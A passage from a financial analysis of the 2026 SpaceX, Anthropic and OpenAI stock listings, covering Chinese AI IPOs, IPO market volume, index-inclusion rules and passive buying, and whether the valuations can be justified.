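| Net loss in 2024 | about $410 million | $465 million |
| First-day gain | 13% | 109% |

Zhipu made most of its money installing its models on the computers of Chinese businesses and public bodies, while MiniMax got most of its revenue from abroad, largely through consumer apps for chatting with AI characters and making videos. Both spent several times their revenue on research. MiniMax's loss also included a charge for revaluing shares held by its investors, much like the charge on Anthropic's convertible notes.

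At their offer prices, MiniMax and Zhipu were each worth about $6.5 billion. That was roughly 90 times MiniMax's annualized revenue of about $71 million, based on the $53.4 million it took in during the first nine months of 2025, and about 125 times Zhipu's annualized revenue, based on the first half of 2025. Anthropic's IPO valued it at only about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

By late February both companies' shares were trading at around six times their offer prices. That was encouraging for Anthropic and OpenAI, because it showed that stock market investors would buy shares in loss-making model developers. But it was weak evidence of what those investors would pay for a much larger company. Zhipu sold only about 8.5% of its shares, and most went to cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before the offering opens and usually have to hold for six months. That left few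 shares to trade, so the price could swing widely, as SpaceX's did in June. The two companies together raised about $1.2 billion, and Anthropic's basic offering was almost 70 times that.

### Two predictions about the giants

In February Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Mega IPO Redraws 2026 Road Map for Listing Hopefuls* (2026) reported that other companies planning to list did not welcome SpaceX's plans. Stanford wrote the next month that the giants' listings could take up the attention of journalists and investors, the capacity of the banks, and money that would otherwise go to smaller technology IPOs. If the giants' shares swung wildly, particularly as lock-ups ended, other companies might wait for a calmer market. Stanford feared that this could delay a broad recovery until 2027.

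The same note described the opposite possibility. Strong listings would show that public investors were willing to back risky, unprofitable companies. A startup's loss of $1 billion a year would look relatively small beside OpenAI's losses. Venture funds would also get back cash that they could reinvest.

Ian Schuman, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, which had worked on the Cerebras IPO, said in June that a good showing by the largest companies was "going to accelerate things", according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Drive Work to Big Law Practices* (2026). His firm earns fees from IPOs, so he had reason to be optimistic. Ryan Dzierniejko of the law firm Skadden said that disappointing prices could make other companies more cautious.

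The fear about money is the weaker part of Stanford's case. American shares are worth more than $60 trillion, so $75 billion is only about a tenth of 1% of what investors already hold, and they can sell some of it to buy new shares. SpaceX and Anthropic also reached buyers whom most IPOs barely touch. Grippi said that SpaceX had allotted 20% of its shares to individuals and Anthropic about 15%, compared with the low single digits that used to be normal. (Both are below the maximums of 30% and 20% that the companies had set aside.)

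Investors' attention is scarcer than their money. A fund manager who spends two weeks studying SpaceX's accounts cannot spend the same two weeks on a software company worth $3 billion, and that company may get a poor price because few people have looked at it closely. If this effect matters, the number of smaller technology IPOs should fall around the giant offerings, even while investors have plenty of money.

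### What happened to the other offerings

Renaissance Capital's figures exclude tiny companies and special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shells that raise money to buy a private business.

| Period | IPOs | Raised | Raised without SpaceX | Same quarter of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2026 | 34 | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 53 IPOs, $8.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 48 | $104.9 billion | $29.9 billion | 44 IPOs, $7.0 billion |

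Eighty-two companies listed in the first half of 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier, but even excluding SpaceX they raised $39.8 billion, more than two and a half times as much. The second-quarter figures for 2026 are from Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026), and the rest are from its *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026).

The advisory firm Stout (2026) counts 186 American IPOs in the same half-year, up 12%. Its totals for earlier years are also far higher than Renaissance's, probably because it includes SPACs. Renaissance's count is better here because SPACs are shell companies with no business of their own to list.

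By 8 September American IPOs had raised a record $146 billion, or $71 billion without SpaceX, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips that already traded in Seoul, raised $26.5 billion of the $71 billion in New York in July. Companies other than SpaceX and SK hynix raised about $44.5 billion in a little over eight months, slightly more than all American IPOs raised in 2025.

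With the $81.3 billion from Anthropic's basic offering, the year's total is at least $227 billion, of which SpaceX and Anthropic raised about two-thirds. Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC counted 836 IPOs worldwide that had raised $227.3 billion by early October, before Anthropic listed.

Other technology companies could still raise large sums after SpaceX raised $75 billion. A month later, SK hynix made the largest offering ever by a foreign company in the United States, and a month after that, Databricks raised $5 billion privately.

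The evidence on whether SpaceX drew attention away from other listings is more mixed. More companies listed in the quarter of SpaceX's listing than in the same quarter of 2025, and Renaissance Capital's podcast *Two Storms, the Big Three, and Software's Return* described seven IPOs lining up for one of the busiest weeks since 2021 just as SpaceX prepared its roadshow. The market may have encouraged those companies, or they may have hurried to finish before SpaceX took everybody's attention.

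The market then slowed, with only eight IPOs in July compared with a ten-year average of 20 for that month, according to Renaissance Capital's *July IPO Market Update* (2026). Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reports that only nine companies went public in October, seven of them in biopharma, and that the first three IPOs planned for November were all in health care.

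Competition for attention would produce roughly this pattern. Funds that specialise in drug companies do not have to choose between a drug company and Anthropic, so biopharma IPOs could continue while technology companies waited. But technology shares were also falling in the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, and that alone would have made technology companies wait. Databricks is still the only prominent company that has openly said it was avoiding the giants' listings.

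### War, software and other causes

IPOs were already scarce in the first quarter, months before SpaceX listed. Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026) attributes this to a fall in technology shares, new uncertainty over tariffs, trouble in private lending and war in the Middle East. In July the Iran war again held companies back, as did fears about AI spending. Higher interest rates had discouraged listings in earlier years, and they reduce what investors will pay for profits that a young company may earn much later.

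Investors feared that AI would replace some software companies' products, and software share prices collapsed relative to revenue early in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have hurt software IPOs far more with their products than with their listing plans. One exception was Liftoff Mobile, a mobile advertising company, which raised $437 million in June and whose shares rose 21% on the first day of trading.

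Although volatility delayed some listings, other companies that had planned to list in 2027 were asking in the autumn whether they could do so in 2026, according to ION Analytics. An analyst at Renaissance said that after such an unsettled year they wanted to "jump at the first chance they get". They were hurrying because they feared that the market would close again, not because they were following SpaceX's example.

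The giants' success did not set off a rush of new filings either. Sixteen companies filed in August, slightly fewer than in the previous August. The larger companies preparing to list included several that supply power to data centres. Two of these were Aggreko, which rents out generators, and SB Energy, which develops power plants and data centres and whose main shareholder is SoftBank. SB Energy hoped for a valuation of about $50 billion on 2025 revenue of $213 million, because it had a backlog of orders worth nearly $500 billion. OpenAI is one of its main customers, so its prospects depend more on whether OpenAI can keep paying for new data centres than on how SpaceX's shares perform.

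## Would investors pay these prices?

In January 2026, bankers and existing investors expected the public to buy shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic because of the companies' size and growth. Paul Wick, a technology fund manager at Seligman, was doubtful. He said Google and Facebook had been very profitable before they listed, while the AI companies were losing money and kept needing more.

Wick was right about Google and Facebook. Google earned $106 million on revenue of $1.5 billion in 2003, the year before its IPO, and Facebook earned $1 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2011. His description of the AI companies still fits OpenAI, but Anthropic's operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, and SpaceX made a profit in the third quarter. Both have nevertheless kept raising money on a scale Google and Facebook never needed.

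Rob Hilmer, whose firm Goanna Capital held shares in all three companies, told the Financial Times in May that the stock market was short of growing companies and would receive these three extremely well. Other private investors remembered WeWork, an office-rental company valued at $47 billion that withdrew its listing in 2019 after public funds showed little interest. Hilmer called WeWork "a terrible business" and thought the comparison was unfair.

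The dispute is about whether enough investors would buy the shares and whether the companies were worth the price. These questions need different evidence, because a company can sell every share at a price that later looks far too high, or fail to sell good shares in a week when the market is weak.

Buyers did come, though SpaceX and Anthropic needed them for only a small part of each company. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, had expected the market to cope easily, and called SpaceX's offering "a little blip" in Quartz's *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic are preparing massive IPOs*. The article notes that American companies spend about $1 trillion a year buying back their own shares. Investors can put that money into new shares.

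### What a price means when few shares trade

SpaceX's basic offering was $75 billion of shares, or 4.2% of a company valued at $1.77 trillion. Anthropic's was $81.3 billion, or 5.4% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The over-allotment shares raised these percentages to about 5% and 6%.

Companies typically sell 15% to 25% in an IPO, according to Tunguz (2026), in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*. At 15%, SpaceX would have had to raise about $266 billion and Anthropic $225 billion. Together that is more than the $469 billion that all American IPOs raised from 2016 to 2025. (Tunguz gives Google's float as 19%, which is probably a slip. Google sold 19.6 million shares, but they were only about 7% of the company.)

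Harbour Pumps, the invented company, has 10 million shares, of which the public can trade 2.5 million. Suppose investors would buy 2.5 million shares at $12, but would buy all 10 million only at $7. The shares then trade at $12, which values the company at $120 million. If every owner wanted to sell, the price would have to fall to $7, and the valuation to $70 million. Many owners would keep their shares, so the price would fall less than this, but the $12 price reflects only the most enthusiastic buyers.

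When few shares trade, sceptics also find it expensive to borrow them and bet against the company. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that if investors disagree about a company and the doubters cannot easily sell, its shares will tend to be too expensive.

SpaceX's jump in its first days of trading fits this argument. On 16 June, the third day, Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026) ranked SpaceX as the second most expensive company its analysts covered. A small float can also exaggerate a fall, because a few worried holders can move the price. As lock-ups end and more owners can sell, the price should become a better measure of what investors as a whole think.

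### How index funds become forced buyers

An index fund is designed to match an index, so it holds the same companies in the same proportions. When the index provider adds a company, the fund's managers buy its shares without considering whether they are cheap.

1. The provider announces the date and the company's weight, which is the percentage of the index that the company will make up.
2. The fund multiplies that weight by its own assets. A fund with $100 billion needs $800 million of shares in a company with a weight of 0.8%.
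3. To pay for them, the fund sells about 0.8% of everything else it holds.
4. It trades as close as it can to the moment of the change, usually at the last closing price before it. Buying earlier or later could make the fund's return differ from the index's.

Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on Monday 21 December, so most of these funds will probably buy at the close on Friday 18 December.

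Nasdaq changed the rules for this index on 1 May, six weeks before SpaceX listed. Until then, a company needed three full months of trading and a float of at least 10% to join, according to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*. Now a company that ranks among the index's 40 largest can join after 15 trading days, according to Nasdaq's *2026 NDX Changes FAQ* (2026). At the end of 2025, that rank required a market value of about $100 billion. Nasdaq also replaced the minimum float with a limit on weight, which counts a company's shares only up to three times its float, according to its *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026).

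Invesco, which runs the largest fund that tracks the index, gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion with a float of 6%, or $60 billion. Nasdaq would count three times that, $180 billion, which would have been about 1% of the index in March. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they would have to buy $6 billion of the shares, or 10% of the float.

Nasdaq's *NDX Consultation February 2026* (2026) had first proposed five times the float. Critics objected, in a form letter that the SEC published as *Letter Type B*, that funds would have to buy before the market had time to find a price. Nasdaq (2026) also answered a related complaint, that the plan would break the link between a company's weight in the index and the shares people can trade. It said the index had never had such a link for companies with a small float, and that the proposal would create one.

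Nasdaq was right about the weights. Under the old rules, a $1 trillion company with a 10% float would have been weighted at its full market value. By Invesco's figures, funds would have had to buy more than $30 billion of its stock, nearly a third of the available shares. The new rules require smaller purchases, but much sooner, and they admit companies that the old rules would have excluded.

The critics were also right that two or three weeks is very little time to find a price for a new company. Nasdaq, which runs the index and earns money from listings, had a commercial reason to hurry. According to Parekh, SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange.

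Other providers moved quickly too, with one important exception.

| Index provider | Treatment of very large new listings | Anthropic's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq (Nasdaq-100) | Entry after 15 trading days, with weight limited to three times the float | 21 December 2026 |
| MSCI | Early entry | 30 November 2026 |
| FTSE Russell (Russell 1000) | Fast entry above $17.9 billion of investable market value | December 2026 |
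| S&P (S&P 500) | At least 12 months of trading, plus a profit test | Late 2027 at the earliest |

The dates come from Parekh, and the Russell threshold comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026). Quartz reports that the Center for Research in Securities Prices, whose indexes guide more than $3 trillion of Vanguard's funds, also relaxed its float requirement in the spring.

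To join the S&P 500, a company must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. The test uses standard accounting, so Anthropic's paper losses on convertible notes count against it. Roytburg (2026), in *If S&P Dow Jones rewrites its listing rules*, expected S&P to break the profit rule for all three companies. Two days later S&P refused to speed up their entry, as Ars Technica's *S&P 500 rejects SpaceX, also blocking entry for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. SpaceX could qualify in the summer of 2027 if it stays profitable.

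### How much the funds had to buy

When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, funds that track the index had to buy about $8.5 billion of its shares. That was about a tenth of the value of the shares in its IPO, at the IPO price.

Estimates of passive buying of Anthropic's stock differ by a factor of nearly three. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated $4.6 billion, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Others expect about $6 billion, and JPMorgan expects $12.7 billion. 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026) attributes the gap between the $6 billion and $12.7 billion estimates to Nasdaq's float rule, which it says only the $6 billion estimate includes.

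JPMorgan's analysts surely know the rule, so the two sides probably disagree about the float. It is 1.13 billion shares if only those in the IPO count, and about 1.75 billion with the shares that staff could sell on the first day and those due for release on 15 December. The share price also rose by 46% between the IPO and 3 December. Together, these two differences are more than enough to double an estimate.

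Whichever is right, somebody with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund will end up with only about $60 to $160 of Anthropic. Anthropic will also have a small weight in broader indexes. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) simulated SpaceX's entry into MSCI's American index and found that even with a 25% float, SpaceX would have made up only 0.58% of the index.

Index funds as a whole matter more. Before Anthropic's pricing, the data firm Intropic estimated that they could eventually buy about 28% of the IPO shares, or roughly $19 billion worth, according to *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026). These funds buy regardless of the price, but Anthropic still had to find willing buyers for almost three-quarters of the shares.

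Forced buying doesn't reliably lift a share price either, because hedge funds buy early and then sell to the index funds. SpaceX's shares fell by about 15% in their first six days in the Nasdaq-100. In *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, cites an S&P study of 715 companies that joined the S&P 500 between 1995 and mid-2021. He points out that the price gain from joining shrank over that period even though index funds were growing. Most of those companies had been trading for years with a large float, so the study is weaker evidence about a company that listed a month ago.

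Index rules therefore helped SpaceX and Anthropic sell their shares, but they explain little of the trillion-dollar valuations, because most of the buyers chose to pay those prices. OpenAI's investors were also free to choose, and in the autumn enough of them declined that the company cut its fundraising target.

### How expensive the shares were

The simplest measure of price for a company with little or no profit is the price-to-sales ratio, its market value divided by its yearly revenue. These companies are growing so fast that the ratio depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. The table below uses the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four where that figure is available.

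| Company and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, IPO, 2004 | $23 billion | $2.8 billion | 8 |
| Facebook, IPO, 2012 | $104 billion | $4.2 billion | 25 |
| Saudi Aramco, IPO, 2019 | $1.7 trillion | $356 billion (2018) | 5 |
| SpaceX, January 2026 | $800 billion | $15.5 billion (2025, without xAI) | 52 |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | $500 billion | $13 billion (2025) | 38 |
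| Anthropic, January 2026 | $350 billion | $9 billion (run rate) | 39 |
| SpaceX, IPO, June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | $18.8 billion | 94 |
| Anthropic, IPO, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, private round, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (run rate) | 25 |
| SpaceX, early December 2026 | $1.7–1.8 trillion | $58.4 billion | about 30 |
| Anthropic, 3 December 2026 | $2.2 trillion | $67.8 billion | 32 |

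Anthropic's IPO was cheaper than Facebook's by this measure, though Facebook kept 27 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. Anthropic's valuation was about 43 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. SpaceX was far more expensive than any of the others. Its ratio of valuation to revenue has since fallen by two-thirds because its revenue tripled while its valuation hardly changed.

Aramco's low ratio shows that revenue alone is a poor guide to a company's value. Aramco made a profit of $111 billion in 2018, and the buyers of its shares valued it at about 15 times that. Investors pay a high multiple of revenue when they expect the revenue to grow fast and eventually produce a good profit.

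In August, investors compared Anthropic with Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and with SpaceX and Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Such comparisons help a bank choose a price that the market will accept, but they can't show that the price is sensible, because the other companies may be too expensive as well. Nvidia, which was very profitable, traded at only 21 times its revenue in May.

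### What $1.5 trillion requires

A buyer who wants 10% a year needs each $100 to become $259 in ten years. Anthropic pays no dividends, so the return has to come from the share price, and a company worth $1.5 trillion today would have to be worth $3.89 trillion in 2036.

By then Anthropic should be growing more slowly, and investors will probably value it on its profit. If they pay 25 times yearly profit, a normal price for a strong large company, Anthropic needs to earn $156 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $100 billion in 2024. If Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs yearly revenue of $622 billion. The table shows how the required revenue changes with other assumptions.

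| Share price in 2036 | 15% profit margin | 25% profit margin | 35% profit margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times profit | $1,297 billion | $778 billion | $556 billion |
| 25 times profit | $1,037 billion | $622 billion | $445 billion |
| 30 times profit | $865 billion | $519 billion | $371 billion |

Revenue has to grow by about 25% a year from the third quarter's annualised $67.8 billion to reach $622 billion in the middle case. The easiest case requires growth of 19% a year and the hardest 34%. These figures assume that Anthropic issues no more shares. If staff pay and new fundraising increase the number of shares by 2% a year, the revenue needed in the middle case rises to about $760 billion.

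A simpler calculation by Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, gives a much lower requirement. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) assumes a valuation of 25 times profit, so $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion of profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. But the calculation ignores how long Anthropic would take to reach that profit. If it took ten years and the company still traded at 25 times profit, it would be worth $1.4 trillion in 2036, and investors who bought at that valuation would have earned nothing.

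Phalippou is sceptical even of the lower requirement. He doubts that anyone can forecast a business whose main product barely existed a few years ago. In March, only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, where each scored around 1,500. If customers can switch easily between similar models, competition will hold down prices, and the makers of chips and suppliers of electricity may keep most of the profit. (His own valuation of "under $1 billion" can hardly be literal, since Anthropic held over $110 billion in cash.)

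### Published valuations

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion on 28 October, three weeks before the IPO, and so almost exactly matched its final price. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese account, gives his main assumptions:

- revenue close to $1 trillion in 2036
- an operating margin of 27.5%
- $3 of additional revenue for each additional dollar invested
- a cost of capital, the return investors require, of 9.74%

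His revenue figure is higher than the $622 billion above mainly because his margin is before tax and his value works out at only about 18 times after-tax profit in 2036, assuming a 25% tax rate. The forecast is ambitious because Anthropic alone would need four times the revenue that all AI products and services now bring in, which *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) puts at about $250 billion a year.

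Damodaran gives a range of $200 billion to $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's 2036 revenue. If value rises and falls in proportion to revenue, which is only roughly true, Anthropic is worth about $300 billion at the bottom of that range and $2.2 trillion at the top. On 3 December its valuation was already $2.2 trillion. If Damodaran's central forecast is right, an investor who buys at that price will earn between 5% and 6% a year, little more than a US government bond pays.

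His low case is quite pessimistic about revenue. In it, Anthropic reaches in 2036 the $190–200 billion that was forecast for 2028, according to the August Reuters report. But Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, also found reasons for caution. Five customers supply 25% of Anthropic's revenue, companies may cut their spending on AI in bad times, and the company's credit rating is BB+, just below investment grade.

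Other published valuations are much lower or depend almost entirely on next year's revenue. According to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026), the research firm New Constructs argued that a $2 trillion valuation would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 and that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn if, after next year, revenue grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. The return would be 2.2% to 4.5% a year if next year's revenue were $82 billion, and 11.4% to 13.9% if it were $193 billion. The $82 billion figure now looks too low, because Anthropic's run rate had already reached $81 billion at the end of October.

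Damodaran's *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* valued the company at $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion, or about $100 a share, compared with an IPO price of $135. He assumed that SpaceX's AI business would eventually reach revenue of $160 billion with an operating margin of 25%, and that Starlink's margin would reach 60%. He declined to buy at the IPO price but also refused to bet against the shares, because he thought they might well jump after listing.

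Careful people can therefore value the same company at $144 billion or $1.48 trillion. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how big the AI market will be in ten years and how much of each dollar the developers will keep. Anthropic's IPO price was defensible for an investor who shared Damodaran's optimism about both. Justifying SpaceX's price took more optimism than that, as does justifying Anthropic's current price.

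### Returns after earlier listings

Buyers of newly listed shares have done poorly on average. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), Ritter studied 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. Over three years, investors who bought at the first day's close gained 34%, while similar companies that were already listed gained 62%. Tim Loughran and Ritter found the same pattern in *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995). The 4,753 IPOs they studied from 1970 to 1990 returned about 5% a year over five years, compared with 12% for similar companies that had not issued shares.

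Chester Spatt, a former chief economist of the SEC, told Quartz that companies go public when their owners see strong valuations and plenty of demand. Investors who buy at such times are likely to be paying too much.

High price-to-sales ratios have a worse history, though one period dominates it. The more than 600 technology companies in Ritter's data that listed in 1999 and 2000 ended their first day trading at a median of over 40 times revenue. American IPOs from those two years lost about half their value on average over the next three years. Most of these companies were tiny, however, and none had revenue close to Anthropic's. Ritter has found that companies with substantial sales do much better after listing than those with very little, so the comparison justifies caution but doesn't predict how Anthropic's shares would perform.

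Very large IPOs have usually fallen in their first year, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI Can Rewrite History for Megacap IPOs* (2026). Of the six largest American IPOs between 2005 and 2025, five were below their IPO price a year later: Alibaba by a few per cent, Facebook, General Motors and Uber by roughly 30%, and Rivian by more than half. Only Visa had gained, by about a fifth. Six companies are far too few to establish a rule, and the pandemic and the technology slump of 2022 account for some of the losses.

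Bloomberg's article also includes the argument that these companies are so large and so important to the market that the old comparisons may not apply. Max Gokhman of the fund manager Franklin Templeton expected them to quickly gain a place in indexes and the attention of individual investors. That would create demand for the shares, but SpaceX had plenty of demand and still traded below its IPO price within seven weeks. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than that of any of the six, which is a better reason to expect a different result.

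The companies' size also limits what buyers can gain. Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic* warns that private investors may already have taken most of the profit. Nvidia was worth less than $600 million when it listed in 1999, so it could grow several thousandfold. Even a tenfold rise from its IPO price would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion, a quarter of today's American stock market.

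### What the first months of trading can show

SpaceX has traded for less than six months and Anthropic for just over two weeks. Their prices are good evidence that buyers exist and that both companies could probably sell more shares if they needed to, but they are a poor guide to what the companies are worth. Anthropic's share price swung so widely in those two weeks that it cannot have been close to the right value the whole time.

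A few more years of trading would be little help in judging the prices. Suppose a share's yearly return typically varies by 50 percentage points around its average, which is plausible for a volatile technology company. An investor would need about 400 years of trading to tell from the share price alone whether that average was 10% or 5%. Facebook's shares lost nearly a third of their IPO price in the first year but later rose more than tenfold, so even a bad first year did not mean that the first buyers had paid too much.

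The companies' accounts will provide more evidence, and sooner. In the middle case above, Anthropic needs revenue of about $85 billion in the first year, and its run rate was within $4 billion of that by the end of October. Its profit margin is much further from the 25%, after tax and all costs, that the middle case requires. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, before tax and share-based pay.
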